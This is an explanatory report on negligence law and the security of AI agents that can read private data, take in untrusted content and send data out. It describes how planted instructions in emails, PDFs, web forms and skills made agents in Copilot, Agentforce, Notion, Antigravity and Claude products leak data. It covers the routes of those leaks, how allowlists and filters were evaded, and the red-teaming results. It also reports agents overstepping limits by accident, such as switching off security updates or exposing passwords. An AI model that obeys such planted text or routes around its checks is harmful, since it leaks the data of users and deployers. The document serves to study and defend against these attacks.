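# Reasonable care in deploying AI agents that combine private data, untrusted input and external communication

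## What are the three capabilities, and why is their combination dangerous?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look things up and take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to sort email, answer customers, search files and write software. Many of these agents can read private data, take in content that strangers wrote, and send messages outside the company. An outsider who controls one piece of that content can sometimes use it to make the agent send private data away. The software developer Simon Willison named the combination of these three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Negligence law and data-protection statutes govern whether a company that sets up such an agent has taken reasonable care, and the answer depends a good deal on how agents work.

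Take a retailer that puts an agent in charge of its customer-support inbox. The agent reads each email, looks up the sender's record and sends a reply.

| Capability | What the support agent has |
|---|---|
| Private data | Names, addresses, order histories and payment status in the customer database; earlier correspondence; staff notes |
| Untrusted input | Incoming emails and attachments; web pages that an email links to, if the agent can open them; text that customers typed into their own records |
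| External communication | Replies, with their recipients, copied addresses and attachments; links and images inside a reply; any web request that a tool makes |

The customer database is both private data and untrusted input. It belongs to the retailer, but it contains text written by outsiders, such as a delivery note that a customer typed in March and the agent reads in June as part of the retailer's own record.

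### How an agent calls its tools

A language model produces only text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. For the support agent, that program first sends the model a text containing the retailer's instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's email. The model answers in a fixed format with the name of a tool and the values to give it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a common standard for such calls, published an example in July 2026 in which the tool is "search" and the value is "otters". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. One customer email might take three rounds, one each to find the record, check the order and send the reply.

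*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds memory and planning to the list of an agent's parts. According to the guidance, agents differ from ordinary chatbots because they pursue loosely specified goals over many steps without continuous human intervention. The retailer's agent can therefore send an email in the third round while nobody at the retailer is watching.

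The model reads the retailer's instructions, the customer's words and the database's contents as one continuous text. Developers mark off the parts with tags and train models to put the company's instructions above the user's and to treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are only labels within the text, and the model can weigh other cues against them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on tags to identify who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. In one open OpenAI model, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability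 of being reasoning when the tags were correct, and 83 percent when all the tags were removed. The writing style was enough for the model to represent the text as reasoning, and style had more effect than the tags when the two conflicted. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where confusion about roles was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. Results may well differ for newer models, but a deployed agent still depends on the model to infer who is speaking.

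### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions planted in the content it reads, as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term in September 2022 for a flaw that others had already found. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he illustrates it with a translation app. The developer writes an instruction to translate into French, and the program adds whatever the user types. If the user types a new request instead of a passage to translate, the app may carry out that request. This does little harm in a translation app. The support agent combines trusted and untrusted text in the same way, but it can also read a customer database and send messages.

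People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own rules, for instance to get a dangerous recipe. Willison (2025), in the collected posts *Prompt injection*, distinguishes the two by their targets. Jailbreaking attacks the model's safety rules, and its most common harm is an embarrassing screenshot. Prompt injection attacks an application built on the model, and often harms the application's own user. The planted request can be ordinary. A request to forward some sales figures breaks no safety rule and would be fine coming from the sales director, so a filter trained on jailbreaks may let it through. Willison also complains that developers who confuse the terms dismiss prompt injection as the model company's public-relations problem, when the exposed data is their own.

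The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is a language for database commands. If a website carelessly inserts a visitor's text directly into such a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or alter the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

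No equivalent fix exists for language models. For that reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database treats commands and data differently, he points out, while a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Security engineers use "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to misuse them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, he argues, its confusion cannot be engineered away. His objection is largely compatible with Willison's comparison, which concerns the cause of the flaw rather than the remedy. But a deployer who takes the comparison too far will wait for a patch that may never come. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP,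 a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

### The lethal trifecta

A planted instruction does little harm unless the agent has something worth taking and a way to send it. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), data theft becomes possible when one agent can read private data, takes in content that an outsider may have written, and has some way to send information out (exfiltration).

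The support agent has all three capabilities, and the theft would happen through its normal work. An outsider writes to the support address. The agent reads the message as part of its job, looks up records it has permission to access, and replies with the tool the retailer gave it for that purpose. The outsider needs no malware or stolen password. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use connectors, observes that each operation in such a chain looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft. Researchers have reported such leaks in products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab, among many others.

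The attack does not work every time. A language model can respond differently to the same message on each run, so a message that fails today may succeed tomorrow, and passing a test is weak evidence of safety. An attacker can also reword a message as often as they like. Willison therefore puts little trust in filters that catch most attacks and instead recommends removing any one of the three capabilities, which he argues is enough to stop the theft. This works only if the capability is removed completely, and it does not prevent other harms.

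### What remains when one capability is gone

If the retailer cuts off the agent's access to private data, the agent loses the customer database and can answer only general questions about returns and opening hours. An attacker who plants an instruction can then steal much less, but the inbox still contains private data, since people put addresses and complaints in their emails. If the agent works through many emails in one session (one continuous run with the same working memory), an instruction in one email could expose the contents of another. The agent might also send abuse or false promises under the retailer's name, or issue refunds if it has a tool for that. Willison raised this point against Meta's Rule of Two, a later design rule that builds on the trifecta. He argued that combining untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm even when the agent can't reach private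 data.

If the agent instead reads nothing an outsider could have written, outsiders cannot plant instructions, but insiders still can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious employee who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and, in passing, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent, which has broad write access, does both. Their guidance also covers harm without an attacker, such as when an agent whose goal is to keep a server running switches off security updates because they require a restart. A support agent could also attach the wrong customer's record to a reply by mistake. Untrusted input is also hard to remove completely, as the delivery note in the customer database shows.

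The retailer could also remove external communication and have the agent write summaries for staff, who answer customers themselves. Willison considers this usually the easiest capability to remove, but deleting the email tool is not enough, because a tool that fetches a web page, loads an image or offers a link for someone to click can also carry data out. A planted instruction might also lead the agent to display a false error message that persuades an employee to paste data into an outside website. Other attacks can corrupt a decision without sending any data out. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides text that makes the model recommend an interview. Used on the support agent, the same method could win an undeserved refund.

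A support agent's job consists of reading strangers' emails, consulting records and replying, so the retailer cannot remove any of these capabilities and still have the product it wanted. But it can limit which records the agent may open, what the agent does after reading an outsider's text, and where it may send messages.

### How connectors assemble the combination

A retailer that commissioned its agent as a single system would at least have a chance to notice all three capabilities. Many agents instead gain capabilities piece by piece, through connectors. The most common standard for these is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). As Willison (2025) explains in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, an MCP client is the application a person uses, which contains the language model, and an MCP server is a program that offers the client tools, such as searching a mailbox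 or querying a database. MCP is attractive because any client can use any server.

Use has grown fast. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, a count of installations, not people. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers at that time, and millions of people used them every day.

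A support manager at the retailer might connect the mailbox one month, the customer database the next and a web-search tool after that. Each addition is sensible, but nothing warns the manager that the agent now has all three capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledged this problem in March 2026, writing that "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server". Whether a tool for searching emails is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. Some tools nearly provide all three capabilities on their own. For example, an agent that can run any command on a computer can both read files and send them.

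MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, for example that a tool only reads data or that it interacts with the outside world. Each hint describes a single tool, and a dishonest server can supply false hints. The maintainers knew of no client that displayed the hints when asking a user to approve an action. Most clients treated installing a server as a sign of trust.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large survey of MCP servers, found that 27.2 percent offered at least one tool an attacker could exploit, and that nearly every category of server included all three capabilities. The figure measures opportunities for attack, not actual thefts or how often people combine the tools in practice. Willison objects that the design leaves critical security decisions to end users, which he does not think is "a reasonable thing to ask" of them.

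### The parties, and the elements of negligence

The retailer is the deployer. It chooses the support agent's data, tools and permissions and puts the agent to use. The vendor sells or hosts the agent product, and the model developer trained the language model inside it. One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells applications built on its own Claude models. Independent programmers may have written the connectors. The other parties are the customers whose records the agent holds and an attacker, who may never be identified.

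A customer harmed by a leak might sue the retailer for negligence, the branch of common law that deals with carelessness. The customer would have to prove that the retailer owed a duty to take care, that it breached this duty by falling short of reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Reasonable care is the care a reasonably prudent person or organisation would take in the same circumstances.

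## How have deployed agents leaked private data?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and gives its language model whatever looks relevant. That material can include an email from an outsider. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, showed that a single such email could make Copilot leak a company's private data. They told Microsoft in January 2025 and published the flaw in June under the name EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

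Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that "zero-click" means the victim did not have to open or click anything. The attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related matter. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed its instructions, and wrote sensitive material into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to a server outside the company. The attack could leak anything in the model's working text, including the earlier chat and any file Copilot had fetched.

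Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the attack got past all of them. A filter for planted instructions did not catch the email, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in certain formats. The browser loaded images only from an allowlist of domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch outside addresses on request. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email could include an instruction not to cite it.

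Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. A company that used Copilot in early 2025 therefore had few decisions for a court to examine. It could have reduced the loss by limiting which documents Copilot could read, or it could have kept Copilot from reading any outside email.

### Channels that nobody had counted as outbound

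In most of the disclosed cases, the data leaked through a feature that people think of as reading or displaying content. When a program loads a web address, it sends that address to the server, so anyone who can influence the address can put data in it.

Notion, which makes software for notes and company documents, released AI agents with its version 3.0 in September 2025. A day later, Willison passed on a finding by the researcher Abi Raghuram in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The untrusted input was a PDF with hidden white text on a white background. If someone asked the agent to summarise the PDF, the hidden text could make it collect client names and revenue figures from the team's workspace and send them out through its web-search tool, which accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms. A retailer could easily make the same mistake by giving its support agent a search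 tool for product questions, since few people would think of a search box as a way to send a message.

Anthropic anticipated this danger when it designed the tool that lets Claude open web pages. Claude's chat product remembers facts from a user's earlier conversations, and an attacker might try to make Claude open an address that contains them. Anthropic therefore let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that those links were enough to leak data. A site's owner can record which links a visitor opens, and when the site offers many links, the visitor's choices convey information. Paul recovered the user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed its hostile text only to Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

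Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft account, leaked data through messages it sent to the user. Microsoft promised in its documentation that the agent would ask permission before it sent an email or posted a message in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, reports that messages addressed to the user needed no approval. Such a message can expose data to people other than the user because it can include images from outside sites, which the mail or chat program requests when the user opens the message. The agent could also create download links that work for anyone who has them, so anyone who obtained a leaked link could download the file.

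The planted instructions in that test were five lines in an 81-line "skill", a file of reusable instructions that a user might find online and upload. The attack succeeded in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the one chosen automatically, searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents, including every one used in the agent's other sessions that week.

### Allowlists that included an attacker's destination

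Several of these products restricted where data could go. Salesforce sells customer databases, and its Agentforce agents work inside them. Its standard features include a web form that saves details from visitors to a company's site directly in the database. In 2025 the security company Noma submitted instructions for the agent through one of these forms. When an employee later asked the agent about the entry, the agent gathered the email addresses of other prospective customers and put them in the web address of an image.

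Salesforce let its pages load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. Anyone could have bought it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Researchers at Noma, which named the flaw ForcedLeak, registered the domain and received the data there.

In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that a web page posing as a technical guide could make the agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity collect a programmer's code and cloud passwords. The agent's browser was limited to approved domains, but Willison points out that the default list included a public service where anyone can set up an address and log the requests it receives. In the same test, Antigravity's file-opening tool blocked access to the file containing the passwords, so the model read it with a general command tool.

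Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could download them.

A domain name identifies whose servers receive the data, but not who can read it there. If the retailer allowed its agent to contact a single well-known file-sharing service, it would have the same gap as Claude Cowork, because an attacker can open an account with that service too. The Salesforce case shows that a list of allowed domains can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. An outbound control like this needs to restrict accounts as well as domains, and someone has to keep checking the list.

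### What the vendors changed

Some vendors treated these findings as bugs and others as known product limitations. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* quotes a Salesforce spokesperson who called the security landscape for prompt injection "complex and evolving".

| Product and date of disclosure | Vendor's response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), June 2025 | Finished a patch in May 2025, before publication | Infosecurity Magazine |
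| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | No change reported at disclosure | Willison |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak), September 2025 | Secured the expired domain; blocked agents from sending output to untrusted addresses | Hackread |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Listed data exfiltration as a known issue that it was working to fix | Willison |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | No change reported at disclosure | Willison |
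| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | No change reported at disclosure; administrators can block file downloads, at a cost to ordinary use | PromptArmor |
| Claude's web-fetch tool, July 2026 | Stopped the tool from following links found on pages it had opened | Willison |

Salesforce and Anthropic each closed the route through which the data had leaked. Neither fix made the model less likely to follow planted instructions, so another researcher could still extract data by finding a different route.

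*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about a year later the security company Zenity again got customer data out of Salesforce's Agentforce by planting instructions through the public web form. Salesforce's new control, called Trusted URLs, removed untrusted addresses from the agent's output. Zenity evaded it by using DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, because a lookup can also carry data. The test extracted company names and deal sizes, but Zenity notes that it could have requested any record the agent's query tool could reach. Zenity reported the flaw, which it named SalesBleed, in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

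Microsoft's products have had more such flaws. In June 2026 the company patched SearchLeak, an attack found by the security company Varonis that exposed a user's inbox and stored files after one click. The data left through Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, according to TechRadar. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Copilot, presented as a sequel to EchoLeak one year after the original. The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, was behind both disclosures.

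All three attacks began with an email that the victim never had to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the data got out. In one attack, Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data. In another, Copilot wrote the data into a link inside a new document, and Microsoft's background software later opened the link. In the third, Copilot ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access but had some. Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026. Its filters for planted instructions had stopped none of the attacks, and Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made".

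The Next Web draws a different lesson from the Copilot leaks up to SearchLeak. It argues that prompt injection makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again, which would mean that security teams already know how to fix the flaws. Many of the individual routes did rely on familiar flaws, and closing them is worthwhile because a rule enforced by ordinary software holds even when an attacker has fooled the model. But Microsoft and Salesforce closed the routes one at a time while their agents could still communicate externally in other ways, and Copilot gained new routes as Microsoft added the ability to write files and run code. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, instead limits outbound requests in general.

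The fixes also left deployers with different amounts of work. Microsoft applied its ReLeak patches on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce customers were advised to enforce the Trusted URLs control and search their existing records for suspicious form entries. A company that ignored such advice would find it harder to blame the vendor for a later leak.

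### Demonstrated harm and actual harm

In all of these cases, the people known to have extracted data were researchers testing a product. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. The accounts of the other leaks name no victims.

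That is limited reassurance, because a victim might never notice an attack. In EchoLeak, the attacker could write the email so that Copilot left it out of its list of sources, and Copilot Cowork's activity display never showed the contents of the message that leaked the files. A vendor can search its own logs for signs of an attack, but outsiders cannot check how well it searched.

Aim, Cato and PromptArmor, which found these flaws, all sell protection against the kind of attack they describe, so they have a reason to stress the danger. EchoLeak scored 9.3 on a standard 10-point severity scale and ForcedLeak scored 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, but these scores rate how bad an attack could be and are not evidence that one took place. The vendors' patches are better evidence that the flaws were real, since Microsoft and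 Salesforce had little reason to patch against attacks that did not work.

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI agents, but there is much less public evidence of outsiders stealing a deployer's data through planted instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In September 2025, however, Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". As an example of real trouble, the magazine cited the delivery company DPD, which switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear at them. Willison had also predicted that 2026 would bring a coding-agent security disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and in August 2026 he still hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year.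 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did suffer a real intrusion in July 2026.

Some of the clearest reports of actual exposure seem to involve no attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. Two months earlier, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, reported that agents had left screenshots containing technology companies' sensitive data in the open. A filter for planted instructions would not help with accidents like these, because they involve no planted instructions. Limits on what the agent can read and where it can put its output would help with both accidents and attacks.

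## Can the model or a filter be trusted to refuse planted instructions?

Microsoft's filters missed the planted instructions in both EchoLeak and ReLeak. But models have become much harder to trick since 2025, and Anthropic has published a test in which every attack failed. If a deployer could rely on results like that, the retailer could safely leave its support agent with all three capabilities. The improvement comes from two defences, both of which depend on recognising an attack. The model developer trains the model to ignore planted instructions, and the vendor may add a classifier, a separate program that labels incoming content or proposed actions as safe or suspicious.

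### How the two defences work

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it tasks in which an email or web page contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the instruction. Some companies also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI has a model called GPT-Red that attacks its other models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

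Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but it does not remove the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. An attacker who finds the right writing style may still succeed.

A classifier can check what the agent reads, what it is about to do, or both. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company's coding agent checks both when in auto mode. When Claude opens a web page, a file or a tool's output, a probe checks the content for attempts to take control of the agent. If the probe finds one, it adds a warning to what Claude reads, but the protection still depends on the model heeding that warning.

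Another classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for human approval.

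Checking actions can also prevent accidents. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Nobody had planted an instruction, but auto mode still blocked the attempt.

Planted instructions would be harder to detect in the retailer's inbox than on a programmer's computer, because customers' emails consist largely of requests. A message asking for an invoice to go to a new address might come from a customer who has moved house or from a thief, and the wording could be identical. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also more harmless emails. If the inbox receives 10,000 emails a day and the classifier wrongly stops 1 percent of them, staff have to sort out 100 harmless emails a day.

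### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is one designed to beat a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences it cites include a small classifier trained to detect planted instructions and the "sandwich defence", which places untrusted text between two statements of the real task. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of being able to study a defence after the defender has settled on its design.

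In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes experiments with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich built for testing agents. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as handling email, and comes across text containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. NIST tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

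The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings they weren't designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about a deployer's system.

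Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, so its 81 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for current products. But a company that had tested the model only with existing attacks would have underestimated its exposure by a factor of seven.

About a year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a much larger exercise. The security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 leading models in several kinds of agent, and NIST analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

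That result shows that every model could be beaten, but the success rate may still have been very low, since each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. Two other findings are more useful to a deployer. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable models were not always more resistant, so a deployer cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest. Attacks developed on more resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare.

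### Results for recent models

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat used the card for Claude Opus 4.6 to show how much the rate depends on the agent's surroundings. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but many succeeded when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Later figures appear in Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's review of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

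| Model and date | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent operating a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same agent with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied |
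| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests of instructions planted in tool content | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's tests of instructions planted in outside content | 2.87% | Cross |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 97.13 percent of indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in material from a tool. A deployer worried about strangers' emails and web pages needs the indirect figure. TechRepublic adds that such percentages count successful attempts within OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

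The models seem to be improving. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But each rate applies only to one version of a model in one kind of test. Anthropic and OpenAI both released successors in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*; OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6.2 System Card*), and a deployer that switches to one of them cannot assume the old rate still holds.

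### What 99 percent means over many attempts

Suppose the retailer's defences stop 99 percent of attacks, and an attacker sends 100 different emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. At GPT-6 Sol's attack success rate of 2.87 percent, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts and about a 95 percent chance after 100.

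Willison made the same point in September 2025, writing that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". A 1 percent failure rate would be excellent for a spam filter, where each failure wastes a few seconds, but a single failure in the support agent could expose every record the agent can open.

Real attempts are often not independent, however. When NIST tried five attacker tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If the attempts had been independent, success within 25 would have been practically certain. Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern, with a success rate of 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. If those attempts had been independent, the rate would have exceeded 50 percent by the fourth attempt and been close to 100 percent long before the 200th.

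The likely reason is that some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating a weak one achieves little. This helps a retailer when someone keeps sending the same email, but it helps less if the attacker can find out which emails work and send only those.

Independence also matters when a deployer combines defences. If 1 percent of attacks succeed against the model and a classifier misses 1 percent, multiplying the two gives a combined failure rate of one in 10,000. That figure holds only if the classifier catches the attacks that succeed against the model at least as often as it catches others. If both fail on the same attacks, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples, the combined rate could be as high as 1 percent. An adaptive attacker looks for messages that get past both, as the EchoLeak email did.

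### The test in which every attack failed

The most impressive recent result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with planted instructions, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against several models. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

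The test also covered GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time with a setting that reviews actions automatically, and 19.03 percent of the time with full access and no review. The automatic review therefore stopped about seven in ten attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a new version of the review before Anthropic published, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

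OpenAI's figure for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77 percent, about a fifth of what Trajectory Labs measured with full access. The two tests used different attacks in different environments, and a deployer who saw only one would have little idea how much the results can vary.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 0.4 percent bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent for 720 attempts, a cutoff statisticians commonly use. A higher true rate would probably have produced at least one success.

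But Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that resists a scenario once will often resist it again. If the ten runs always agreed, the test would amount to 72 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be about 4 percent. The right bound is probably between 0.4 and 4 percent. Even at 0.4 percent per attempt, an attacker would have a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

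The test also reveals little about what auto mode's classifiers contribute, because the models refused nearly all of the attacks on their own, leaving the classifiers very little to catch. Without auto mode, and with permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

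Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the action classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. In Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers, the classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands.

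### Why a fixed test is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker

Both upper bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them unchanged on newer ones. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks developed on a weaker model seldom worked on a more resistant one. So if the newer Claude models are more resistant than Opus 4.7, we would expect a very low success rate even if someone working directly against Opus 5 could break it.

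A fixed test estimates how often attacks from a particular collection succeed, but an attacker needs only one that works. If one in every 1,000 possible wordings of an attack succeeds reliably, a test of 720 randomly chosen wordings would miss all the successful ones about half the time, and the product would get a perfect score. An attacker who then found one of them could reuse it with a success rate close to 100 percent.

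The attacker can also look for a working attack in private. Anyone can buy access to Claude Code and many of the other agents that companies deploy, practise on their own copy, and send the deployer only the finished attack. The deployer's logs would then contain no earlier failed attempts to warn of it. NIST's staff did much the same when they developed attacks on some tasks and used them on others.

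A better test would give skilled attackers the exact model and classifier, let them see the results and revise their attacks, and report the success rate by number of attempts. The adaptive coding tests in the Fable 5 card come closer to this, with 200 attempts per scenario, and they found successful attacks. No test can rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet, but letting testers adapt at least measures resistance to the relevant threat, an attacker who adapts.

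Anthropic's staff were more confident. One of them, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He suggested a case he thought no version of auto mode could handle, in which the setup instructions for a software package tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Following setup instructions is a normal part of programming, so the request would not look suspicious.

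Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how Claude downloaded an archive and ran code that, without Claude noticing, loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed afterwards and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

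Rehberger's samples were small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about 15 to 95 percent, but even 15 percent is far above the 0.4 or 4 percent that the earlier test might suggest.

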